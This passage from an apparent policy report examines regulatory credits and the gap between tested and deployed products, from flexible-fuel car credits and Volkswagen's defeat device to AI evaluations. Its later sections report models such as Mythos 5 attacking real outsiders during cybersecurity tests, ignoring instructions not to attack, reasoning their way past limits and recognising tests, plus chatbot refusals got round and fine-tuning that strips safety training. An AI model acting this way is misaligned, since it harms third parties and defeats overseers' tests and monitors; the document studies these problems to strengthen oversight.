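Carmakers could profit from the credit even if their customers never bought E85, because making a vehicle able to use the fuel could cost less than the credit was worth. A study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the agencies cite, estimated that the credit on one flexible-fuel vehicle was worth $319 to $550 to its maker, while adding the capability cost $284 at volumes of 100,000 a year. The Center for American Progress estimated the added cost at $50 to $100 per vehicle, and carmakers told Scientific American it was $100 to $300.

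Economists later used this trade to measure the cost of complying with the standard, which companies rarely disclose. In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, Anderson and Sallee (2011) reason that a maker can raise its average by fitting more vehicles with flexible-fuel equipment or by improving their actual mileage. A maker that wants to maximise profit will use whichever is cheaper until the next step costs the same either way. Outsiders can observe the cost of the equipment, so they can infer what the next improvement in actual mileage would have cost.

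Anderson and Sallee estimated that raising the standard by 1 mpg would have cost makers only $9 to $27 per vehicle. The cost can be this low because a maker has to convert only a small share of its fleet. In a simplified fleet where every vehicle does 25 mpg and a flexible-fuel version counts as 40, converting about 10 per cent of the vehicles raises the official average to 26. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, reports that the two economists put the cost of converting a vehicle at $100 to $200, which is roughly $10 to $21 per vehicle when spread over the whole fleet.

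The estimate depends on carmakers having room to use more of the credit, since a company already at the cap has no such choice. It also covers only a small tightening of the standard, and each further mile per gallon would probably have cost more. Within those limits, the estimate weakens the case for the credit, because carmakers could have made the last small improvement in fuel economy for about what they spent on appearing to make it.

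Carmakers also had little reason to tell anyone about the feature, because they had earned their whole reward by the time the vehicle left the factory. According to the Mackinac Center's account of the research, 75 per cent of surveyed owners did not know their vehicles could use E85, and makers sold 87 per cent of the vehicles in states where at most 1 per cent of stations carried it. Buyers paid nothing extra for the capability, according to comments from Ford and the carmakers' trade association published by NHTSA, the agency that administers CAFE.

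### The case for a capability nobody uses yet

The credit can be defended even though drivers seldom used E85. A vehicle that can switch fuels gives the country an option, and like insurance, that option can be worth paying for even if it goes unused for years.

The argument was serious in 2002, when petroleum supplied about 95 per cent of the energy used in transport. Studies cited in the report to Congress estimated that an oil shock could cost the economy some $600 billion over three years. Cars stay on the road for 15 years or more, so it is too late to equip the fleet once a crisis has begun. Equipping 1.2 million vehicles at $284 each would cost about $340 million, which would pay for itself if it reduced the damage from a single shock by even a tenth of 1 per cent. The vehicles might also encourage filling stations to sell ethanol in ordinary times, since a station needed about 200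 steady customers per grade of fuel to make a profit. The agencies concluded that long-term energy security mattered more than a possible short-term rise in petroleum use.

That calculation leaves out most of the premium. If makers used the credit to let fuel economy slip in the rest of their fleets, the country also burned up to 772 million extra gallons of petroleum by 2000, worth about $1.2 billion at the April 2000 petrol price. The option was also smaller than one would expect from the number of vehicles, because only about 400 million gallons of ethanol were available for them in 2000, beyond what refiners already blended into ordinary petrol. Americans used about 157 billion gallons of highway fuel that year. In a sudden crisis, the vehicles would have run out of ethanol long before they made a noticeable difference to national demand.

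The number of filling stations selling E85 grew slowly, from 121 in 2001 to 182 at the start of 2004 and 3,858 in June 2020, when they were still only 2.6 per cent of all stations. The EPA's *Technical Memorandum Describing Potential Methods for Determining the Weighting Factor (F-Factor)* (2020) attributes some of the later growth to a federal grant programme and an ethanol industry scheme, though it found that the pace had not changed much while they ran. It is hard to say how many stations would have opened without the vehicles, but the vehicles alone were plainly not enough to get pumps built quickly.

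Most owners of flexible-fuel vehicles who lived near an E85 station still bought petrol. *Feasibility and Cost of Increasing US Ethanol Consumption Beyond E10*, an analysis from CARD at Iowa State University, notes that E85 has to be at least 20 per cent cheaper per gallon than ordinary petrol before it costs the same per mile. It seldom was. About 15 million flexible-fuel vehicles were on the road by 2013, but the EPA estimates that E85 supplied only 1.0 to 1.9 per cent of the energy these vehicles used in each year from 2015 to 2019.

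The best evidence in defence of these credits is recent. According to Growth Energy (2024), an ethanol lobby group, nearly 21 million flexible-fuel vehicles and more than 5,000 E85 stations were in place by 2024, Californians' use of the fuel had more than tripled since 2020, and E85 had sold in some markets for nearly $2 a gallon less than petrol. The capability therefore had real value, because some drivers do use it when the price is right, even years after carmakers installed it.

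But the CAFE formula credited makers as though drivers were already using E85 for half their miles, every year, from the first vehicle. A credit for readiness alone would have been worth roughly the cost of the equipment, perhaps with something added for the chance of a crisis. The formula also set no date by which the ability to use E85 had to prove useful. The same distinction applies to AI developers. A developer has a good claim to credit for installing an emergency shutdown system it hopes never to need, but not for a filter that is meant to work on every request and is switched off.

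### Paying for expected use

The 2002 report suggested linking the credit to how much alternative fuel people actually used. The year before, a National Academy of Sciences panel had recommended abolishing the credit. Congress extended it instead, and the EPA fixed the problem through a separate programme, its limits on greenhouse gases from new vehicles.

The EPA's *Draft Guidance for E85 Flexible Fuel Vehicle Weighting Factor* (2013) explains the new approach, which began with model year 2016. By default, the agency counts a flexible-fuel vehicle's emissions as if it ran only on petrol. A maker that wants more can submit data on how much E85 its own vehicles really use, or ask the EPA to set a general weighting factor, called F, from its assessment of real-world use:

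counted emissions = F × emissions on E85 + (1 − F) × emissions on petrol

The agency proposed a factor of 0.20 in 2013 and settled on 0.14 the following year. For a vehicle that emits 330 grams per mile on E85 and 350 on petrol, the 0.14 factor gives 0.14 × 330 + 0.86 × 350 = 347.2 grams per mile. Assuming equal use of the two fuels would have given 340.

From model year 2020 the same factor also replaced the fixed 50 per cent in CAFE, where E85 mileage is still divided by 0.15. The EPA's *Flex-fuel Vehicle F-Factor* (2020), a briefing for state regulators, uses the example of a vehicle that gets 36.6 mpg on petrol and 26.9 on E85. The table shows the formula's results for that vehicle at different shares of E85.

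| Share of E85 in the formula | Official mileage |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent, as in the 1988 act | 60.8 mpg |
| 14 per cent, the EPA's factor | 41.2 mpg |
| 2 per cent, about the highest real share in 2015–2019 | 37.2 mpg |
| None | 36.6 mpg |

The new factor of 14 per cent removed most of the exaggeration but was still at least seven times the real share. In its 2020 memorandum, the EPA described actual use as "far lower" than the factor, yet in the same month it carried the factor over to model year 2020 and beyond, pending a review.

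F was supposed to cover a vehicle's whole life, so the EPA had to forecast E85 sales decades ahead. Its method gave an average F of about 19 per cent for model years 2020 to 2025 when it used the government's 2019 energy outlook, but 2.6 per cent when it used the 2020 outlook. Government forecasters had previously assumed that fuel companies would use ethanol to meet a legal requirement for renewable fuel, and in the 2020 outlook they let cheaper biofuels compete. The estimate fell because of this change to the forecasting model, while drivers kept buying about as much E85 as before.

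Carmakers wanted a higher number. Their trade association calculated a factor of about 0.20 from the 2019 outlook. In one letter, the Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, supported the industry's request for 0.21, which it said makers needed to keep building the vehicles. In another, it asked for 0.25 or more. *EPA Wrong Again on Biofuel Enabling Policies*, an advocacy article from Advanced Biofuels USA, says Volkswagen also proposed more generous treatment than the EPA granted, and accuses the agency of favouring other technologies. That complaint has some merit, because the EPA counted fully electric cars as producing no emissions, even when their electricity came from coal.

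Their other objection was about timing. The Renewable Fuels Association says in *RFA Seeks Certainty and Consistency in EPA Treatment of Flex Fuel Vehicles* (2020) that carmakers will hesitate to invest without assurance that the vehicles will help them comply for several years. The concern is reasonable, because a maker designs a vehicle years before anyone fuels it and controls neither the price of ethanol nor the number of pumps. A regulator can meet that concern by fixing the method of calculation in advance and updating the number on a schedule. But guaranteeing a high number regardless of what drivers do would bring back the original problem of giving credit for cleaner fuel that the cars seldom used.

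The ethanol producers also reported a "precipitous drop" in production of new flexible-fuel vehicles and blamed it on the lack of adequate guidance. If they were right about the cause, the drop shows how much earlier production depended on the credit.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid also has two energy sources, electricity from a charger and petrol or diesel. Regulators again have to estimate how much of each its owner will use, and the share of driving they assign to electricity is called the utility factor.

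According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA fuel economy announcement notes problems with E85*, the US EPA assumed that these owners would mostly use the cheaper, non-petrol energy "since that was a main reason for purchasing the vehicle". The assumption seemed reasonable, but the agency did not extend it to buyers of flexible-fuel vehicles because they had paid nothing extra for the capability.

The European Union could check how cars were actually used, because its rules have required new cars since 2021 to carry a meter that records fuel and energy consumption on the road. Manufacturers and inspection centres pass on the readings. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Plug-in hybrids emitted on average 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, while ordinary petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 per cent more than theirs.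 The Commission's main explanation was that owners charged plug-in hybrids and drove them on electricity much less than the official test assumed. Some manufacturers had cheated on emissions tests for diesel cars, but the gap for plug-in hybrids could arise without cheating.

Newer readings were worse. Transport & Environment, a campaign group that favours fully electric cars, reported in 2025 that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times their official figure. The official method assumed that they drove 84 per cent of their distance on electricity, but the meters recorded 27 per cent. As makers fitted larger batteries, the official figures improved because the formula assumed a higher electric share for cars with more range, but emissions on the road barely changed.

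The EPA's reasoning about price seems to fail mainly where the driver doesn't pay for the fuel. In a 2022 study published by the International Council on Clean Transportation, Plötz and colleagues found that private owners in Europe drove about 45 to 49 per cent of their distance on electricity, while drivers of company cars drove only 11 to 15 per cent. Many employers gave company-car drivers a fuel card but no equivalent for charging at home. Even private owners drove much less on electricity than officially assumed.

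The EU has since changed its curve. For a car with an electric range of 60 kilometres, the old formula gave a utility factor of about 80 per cent. The new one, which applies to new models from 2025 and all new cars from 2026, gives about 50 per cent. The rules adopted in 2023 set a further cut to about 30 per cent for new models from 2027. This is a better fix than the American one because regulators used records of how people had driven instead of a forecast of what they might buy.

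Plug-in hybrids with the same range still get the same utility factor, even if one maker's customers charge every night and another sells mostly to fleets whose drivers never charge. Regulators could use the meter data to set a separate factor for each maker, which would give companies a reason to care whether their customers charge. A similar credit for AI developers would not require a meter, since their own servers can log which requests passed through a filter, but a regulator would need a way to check that the logs are accurate.

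## Systems that pass the test and differ from those in use

Carmakers earned the ethanol credit without cheating on any test. Regulators face a different problem when a product passes a test but then performs differently for customers. eClinicalWorks, an American company, held genuine certificates for health-record software of this kind, and Volkswagen held them for diesel cars.

### Sixteen drug codes

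Under a 2009 law, the US government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt certified electronic health records. The payments also depended on how the recipients used the software, so this credit was better designed than the one for flexible-fuel cars. To get a product certified, a vendor had to attest that it met the official criteria and pass a test run by an approved outside body.

One criterion required the software to retrieve any standardised drug code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* (2017), eClinicalWorks typed only the 16 codes needed for the test into its program. The government also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate log of what users did and sometimes failed to check for interactions between drugs. A regulator that relies on a company's own records to check use could be misled by a log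 like this.

eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million in a settlement that involved no finding of liability. Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* quotes the chief executive as saying the settlement recognised that the company had "addressed the issues raised".

A certifier could have caught this trick by choosing the codes at random. If the full list had 10,000 codes, software containing only 16 of them would have had a 0.16 per cent chance of retrieving a randomly chosen code. A developer that can see an AI benchmark's questions in advance can prepare for it in the same way.

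The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued on the government's behalf. He received about $30 million of the settlement. The company also had to pay for an independent organisation to assess its quality controls for five years and report twice a year. Continuing oversight is sensible for a product that changes with every update, since a single test covers only the version the certifier saw.

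### Volkswagen and the move to the road

Stanley Nachimson, a health-technology expert quoted in RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, compared the case to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that used the steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. The software ran the controls on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, at full strength during the test and weakened them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

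The emissions controls were present in every car and worked when the software enabled them. An inspector would have found nothing missing under the bonnet, and repeating the official test would have confirmed the certificate. Researchers at West Virginia University needed only three diesel cars to expose the problem because they changed the test conditions, measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable analysers. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

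The gap between test and road emissions in Europe went well beyond one company. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars and found that they emitted on average about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Much of that excess didn't require software that detected the test, because makers could tune their engines for the gentle driving and mild temperatures of the laboratory cycle.

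From September 2017, the European Union also required new models to pass a road test. A tester attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. Because the route and the traffic vary, software can't match the drive to a known pattern. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, to give makers time and because portable equipment is less precise. The EU cut that multiple to 1.43 for new models from 2020 and to 1.1 from 2023. Newer diesels emit far less on the road than those approved under the laboratory test alone.

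Some of the gap remained. The road test counts only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a maker can still let emissions rise outside them. Volkswagen's update meant to fix the original cheating installed software that cut back one of the emission controls below 15 °C and above 33 °C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this software was in principle illegal too, since ordinary European weather is often colder than 15 °C. The road test also sets no limit on carbon dioxide.

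The EU also began to check cars after approval. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in their country the year before. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. The AI Act sets no minimum number for the Commission's tests of models.

### The tested version and the released one

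The simplest mismatch in AI is testing one version of a model and releasing another. LMArena, a public website, ranks chatbots by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the site. Meta disclosed in the small print that the entry was an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena then added the released version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

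*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before that release. Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if no variant was designed to game the test. If the scores of 27 equally good models differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. A regulator that accepts a developer's best result should therefore ask how many variants the developer tried.

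The ranking gave Meta publicity but no legal advantage. Safety evaluators often create the opposite mismatch on purpose, by testing a model with fewer protections than customers get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it disables some safety filters to find out what a model can do. Anthropic describes the same practice as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

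There is good reason to test with the filters off, because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that an attacker might later reach by getting round it. But such a test cannot support a credit for the filters or show how the public product behaves. Some customers do get the less protected version, which complicates the distinction between the system tested and the system in use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

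A company may also change a product while someone is testing it. States United, an American group that works on election integrity, was studying answers to voters' questions when Google's AI search replaced its written summaries with lists of links. States United's *AI and Elections* dates the change to around 2 February 2026 and says it affected some topics more than others. The group had collected 216 answers from Google in a preliminary round in late 2025. Those answers came from a version of the product that many users no longer saw a few months later. Outsiders can sometimes detect a changed model by analysing its answers statistically. At the least, a credit should lapse when a company changes the product enough to make the test out of date.

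### Interfaces, hosts and settings

Even when the model stays the same, tests through different services can be hard to compare, as a dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026 shows. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study that put common voter questions to seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, those from Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and those from ChatGPT on one in ten. The full study had collected 151,872 answers by then, but Gardner does not give the size of the October sample, so it is hard to say how precise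 these rates are.

Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, the testers said their own internal check had found Claude's answers through the API and on the web comparable.

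If the testers are right, the consumer safeguards did little for these questions. Anthropic's account would mean that voters who used Claude through another company's product may have gotten worse answers than those who used Anthropic's own. Neither would justify a credit for election safeguards on "Claude" as a whole. The dispute would be easier to settle if Anthropic published which safeguards run on which service and the testers published the comparison.

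Companies attach election safeguards to particular products. Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions on its website, Claude.ai, to improve answers to people who ask how to vote. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a direct feed into ChatGPT of registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials. A business that builds a voter-information service on an OpenAI model can't assume its service gets the same feed.

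Language can matter as much as the interface. Gardner reports that the products refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer for 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Some of those refusals may have been better than a wrong answer, but an English-only test would have missed the difference between the languages.

A chatbot's behavior can change as a conversation gets longer. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, posing as three different New York voters, and all five declined at first. It got around most refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, four of the five produced lists of candidates for the liberal and conservative voters, though none did for the independent. An inspector who asked each chatbot one question would have passed all five. OpenAI objected that the experiment was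 designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. That objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how many voters see such lists, but less so if a company has declared that its chatbot does not recommend candidates.

Customers can alter the model too. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, cite experiments in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safety training. Training on harmless examples could also weaken it. Some developers sell further training as a service, and anyone can do it to an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are free to download. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of such a model has no control over how people use or modify it. A certificate for the original model is weak evidence about the copy that a particular host is running.

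### Labels and protections for teenagers

Field tests avoid many of these problems because the tester uses the product as an ordinary person would. They work well for labels on AI-made images. Several developers attach hidden data to the images and videos their tools produce, and social media platforms have promised to read that data and show users a label. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-made items on several large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of the items. In a smaller test the same year, the Washington Post uploaded one AI-made video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users, in the video's description, that it was artificial.

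Labelling can fail at any step. The generator may not attach the data, or the platform may strip it out or choose not to show it. Bengio and colleagues say that such tools are used inconsistently and that simple editing can remove or degrade the marks. The developer could then truthfully declare that it marks every image, and the platform that it reads the marks, while most users see no label. It would be better to tie credit for either declaration to the share of labels that reach users.

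The most detailed field test of protections for teenagers concerns social media. In September 2025, researchers and campaigners including Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. They tested 47 of the safety features that Instagram had announced for young users and judged that 8 worked as described, 9 reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The ratings involved judgement, and some of the organisations behind the report were campaigning for stricter laws, but others can repeat the method, which used accounts set up as teenagers' and adults'.

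OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and a Washington Post columnist soon got around them by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. The controls applied to an account, while parents presumably wanted them to cover their child on any account. One person's attempt can't show how many teenagers do this.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected laboratory tests, but an AI model may come to treat tests differently without anyone programming it to, because training can teach it to notice signs of an artificial situation. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no such attempts,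 but found that models could tell test scenarios from real use.

AISI got its most important evidence by accident while running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models in July 2026, with access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

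In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied whether this was a one-off. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and measured how often a model would instead try to deliver harmful code to an outsider. They ran the models with the cybersecurity filters off and could read the reasoning each model wrote as it worked. The table shows the results for models from Anthropic (Mythos and Opus) and OpenAI (GPT).

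| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
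| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but GPT-5.5's zero is weak evidence of restraint because its reasoning was mostly about obstacles. A more capable model, or GPT-5.5 with an easier target, might have gone further. A regulator that gave credit based only on the score would treat the two models as equally safe.

Opus 5.5's result of zero is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but their reasoning also mentioned far more often that the task might be a test of their conduct. That possibility came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45 per cent of the time, and the newer Anthropic models gave that answer much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had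 become better at recognising the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a test exaggerate the danger, because a model that takes its surroundings to be simulated may do things it would avoid if it took the people involved to be real. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Its 32 per cent figure is therefore hard to translate into a rate for real use, although the attacks did go beyond the model's instructions.

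The same study found a mismatch between models' answers and their actions that has nothing to do with recognising a test. The researchers recreated the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run when it resumed the task. Even after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the wording of the question, and for some models the gap was clear only with certain wordings.

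Mythos 5 would have given good answers about the limits of its task in an interview or written exam and then ignored those limits during the work, which matters for any credit that relies on such tests. It often used poor arguments that the target was simulated to justify continuing, and every such argument the researchers identified as clearly invalid favoured continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they could not confirm this without details of that training. Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity challenges and relies heavily on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

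The finding also affects monitoring, a safeguard that developers often declare. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The monitor could have run on every request and still missed the problem.

### Why good results cannot rule out a hidden tendency

Testers can prove that a model has a bad tendency by observing it once under fair conditions. Proving that it has none is much harder, even if the model treats tests like any other task. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of getting through 100 independent trials without misbehaving. In a million uses, it would misbehave about 30,000 times. More trials lower the rate of misbehaviour that could plausibly go undetected, but only in situations like those tested.

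Spelda and Stritecky explain the second limitation by comparing language models with ordinary software. Each yes-or-no choice in a program can double the number of routes through it, so 30 independent choices can produce more than a billion routes. Testers can't try them all, so they have to predict the program's reliability from a sample, and the prediction depends on an assumption about where the remaining errors lie. The problem is worse for language models because they accept almost any text.

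Recognition of tests adds a further problem. Take a model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test, and suppose it recognises 90 per cent of tests:

observed rate = true rate × share of tests not recognised = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Testers would see a rate of 1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. With 100 tests, they would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no harmful behaviour, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If the model recognised no tests, that chance would be 0.90^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If it recognised every test, testers could not distinguish it from a harmless model by its test record, however many tests they ran.

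That is an extreme case, and tests are still useful in less extreme ones. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare results with records of real use. In a separate round of tests, UK AISI gave several Anthropic models the record of a sabotage attempt already under way and measured how often they continued it. Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution in interpreting even these results, because models were becoming more aware of evaluations and the tests covered few kinds of misconduct. Lawmakers would disregard that advice if they granted a legal credit for passing an evaluation without requiring further checks.

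### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that lawmakers have already made this mistake. They say AI rules increasingly call for evidence of things such as the absence of hidden objectives, while outside testers can mostly observe only what a model does. They call a safety claim "fragile", even though it may be true, if independent parties can't reproduce the check or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports.

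They define the audit gap for each law or standard as the difference between the access that its accepted evidence presupposes and the access that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They estimate both on a scale of five levels. At the first level, a tester can only ask the model questions. The second adds documents, and the third adds some of the model's internal workings. The fourth gives full access to the model, its training data and its training process. At the fifth, the state does the checking, using legal powers.

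They then colour each instrument green if outsiders can already verify its claims, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if verification would need access that evaluators don't currently have at any scale. Of the 21 rows in their inventory, 16 are amber and 3 are red. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme is split between green and amber, and a UN resolution is uncoded. The red rows are a group of EU AI Act articles that includes the one on human oversight, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

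Singapore does best because it mostly asks for things that tests can measure, such as whether a system treats demographic groups differently or handles specified kinds of faulty input. Seth and Sankarapu accept ordinary testing for claims like these, but they object to using the same tests as proof that a model is not deceptive.

The paper's coding rests largely on the coders' own judgement, as the paper partly acknowledges. Only 4 of the 21 rows were checked against the primary legal text, and the rest rely on secondary sources. SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act have the same access code, behaviour plus documents, yet one is red and the other amber. The discussion refers to four red rows, but the table has three. It also wrongly states that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although SB 53 is one of the four rows reported as checked.

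The reading of SB 53 is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu infer that the law presupposes proof that the model lacks hidden objectives, but a court could find that the developer complied without such proof. They tested whether recoding five disputed amber rows would change their main result, that no instrument is fully verifiable, and it did not. That is a modest test, since a single unverifiable claim keeps an instrument out of the fully verifiable group. The inventory is best read more as an informed argument about where laws require more than tests can provide than as a measurement of how often they do.

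Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact count. They want legal texts to state what behavioural tests can establish and to set different standards of evidence for measurable abilities and for hidden tendencies. They also want the organisations that already test models before release to examine some internal evidence. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and support it in three ways:

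- a probe, which is a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is of the dangerous kind
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether refusals depend on them
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training produced the mechanism

An outside verifier would repeat all three on protected hardware and publish the results, including any failures. The minimum standards would be set before the work began, so the developer could not negotiate them down. The probe, for example, would have to reach 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

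Some evidence suggests that internal access helps. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. That is impressive for a laboratory, but at that rate a million honest responses would still produce 10,000 false alarms. In a separate exercise, teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a hidden objective planted in a model than a team without access to the model's data.

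The proposed pilot may not address the problem that motivates it, because it accepts only claims that a verifier can decide with a set of test cases. "Refuses to help with biological weapons" qualifies, but "has no hidden objectives" would first have to be turned into something testable. The paper recognises that developers could also train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. Cost also limits the pilot. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is still infeasible for models above about 400 billion. If the pilot fails, they think governments should ask developers to prove narrower safety claims.

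## Certified procedures and published safety frameworks

Because testing a model is so hard, regulators often check how the company works instead. They give a company credit for showing that it has a suitable procedure, and infer that its conduct will improve. The risk-framework condition in Texas relies on this inference, as does much of the EU's Code of Practice.

Procedures are useful to regulators because they outlast any one model, inspectors can read them without running experiments, and companies can adapt them to risks that lawmakers do not know about. But procedures help only if staff follow them and doing so reduces harm. Researchers have tested both assumptions in older industries.

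### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on subjects such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Companies had to adopt it to belong to the association, but in the early years no outside auditor checked whether they followed the codes, and the programme had no explicit penalties.

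King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. They compared each company's emissions with those expected from plants of the same size and type, and tracked the difference over time. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

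A later and more critical study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year. A member could therefore have shown a regulator its signed codes and a chart of falling emissions, both genuine, even though the programme had not caused the fall.

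ISO 14001, an international standard first published in 1996, has a better record. It requires a plant to have an environmental policy, targets, assigned responsibilities and internal audits, but does not limit its emissions. To be certified, a plant must pass an audit by an outside firm. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American plants that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. Certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences in past emissions and compliance with the law.

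The outside audit is the obvious explanation for the difference. Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" because auditors check the plant but the public doesn't see their findings, and the worst penalty is losing the certificate. Responsible Care had no such audit or penalty. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

But the programmes also attracted different participants. Whole companies joined Responsible Care as a condition of belonging to their trade association, whereas individual plants volunteered for ISO 14001 and paid for the audit. A manager who already planned to cut emissions might well have wanted a certificate too. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this by modelling which plants would choose to certify, though such a model cannot fully account for unrecorded motives.

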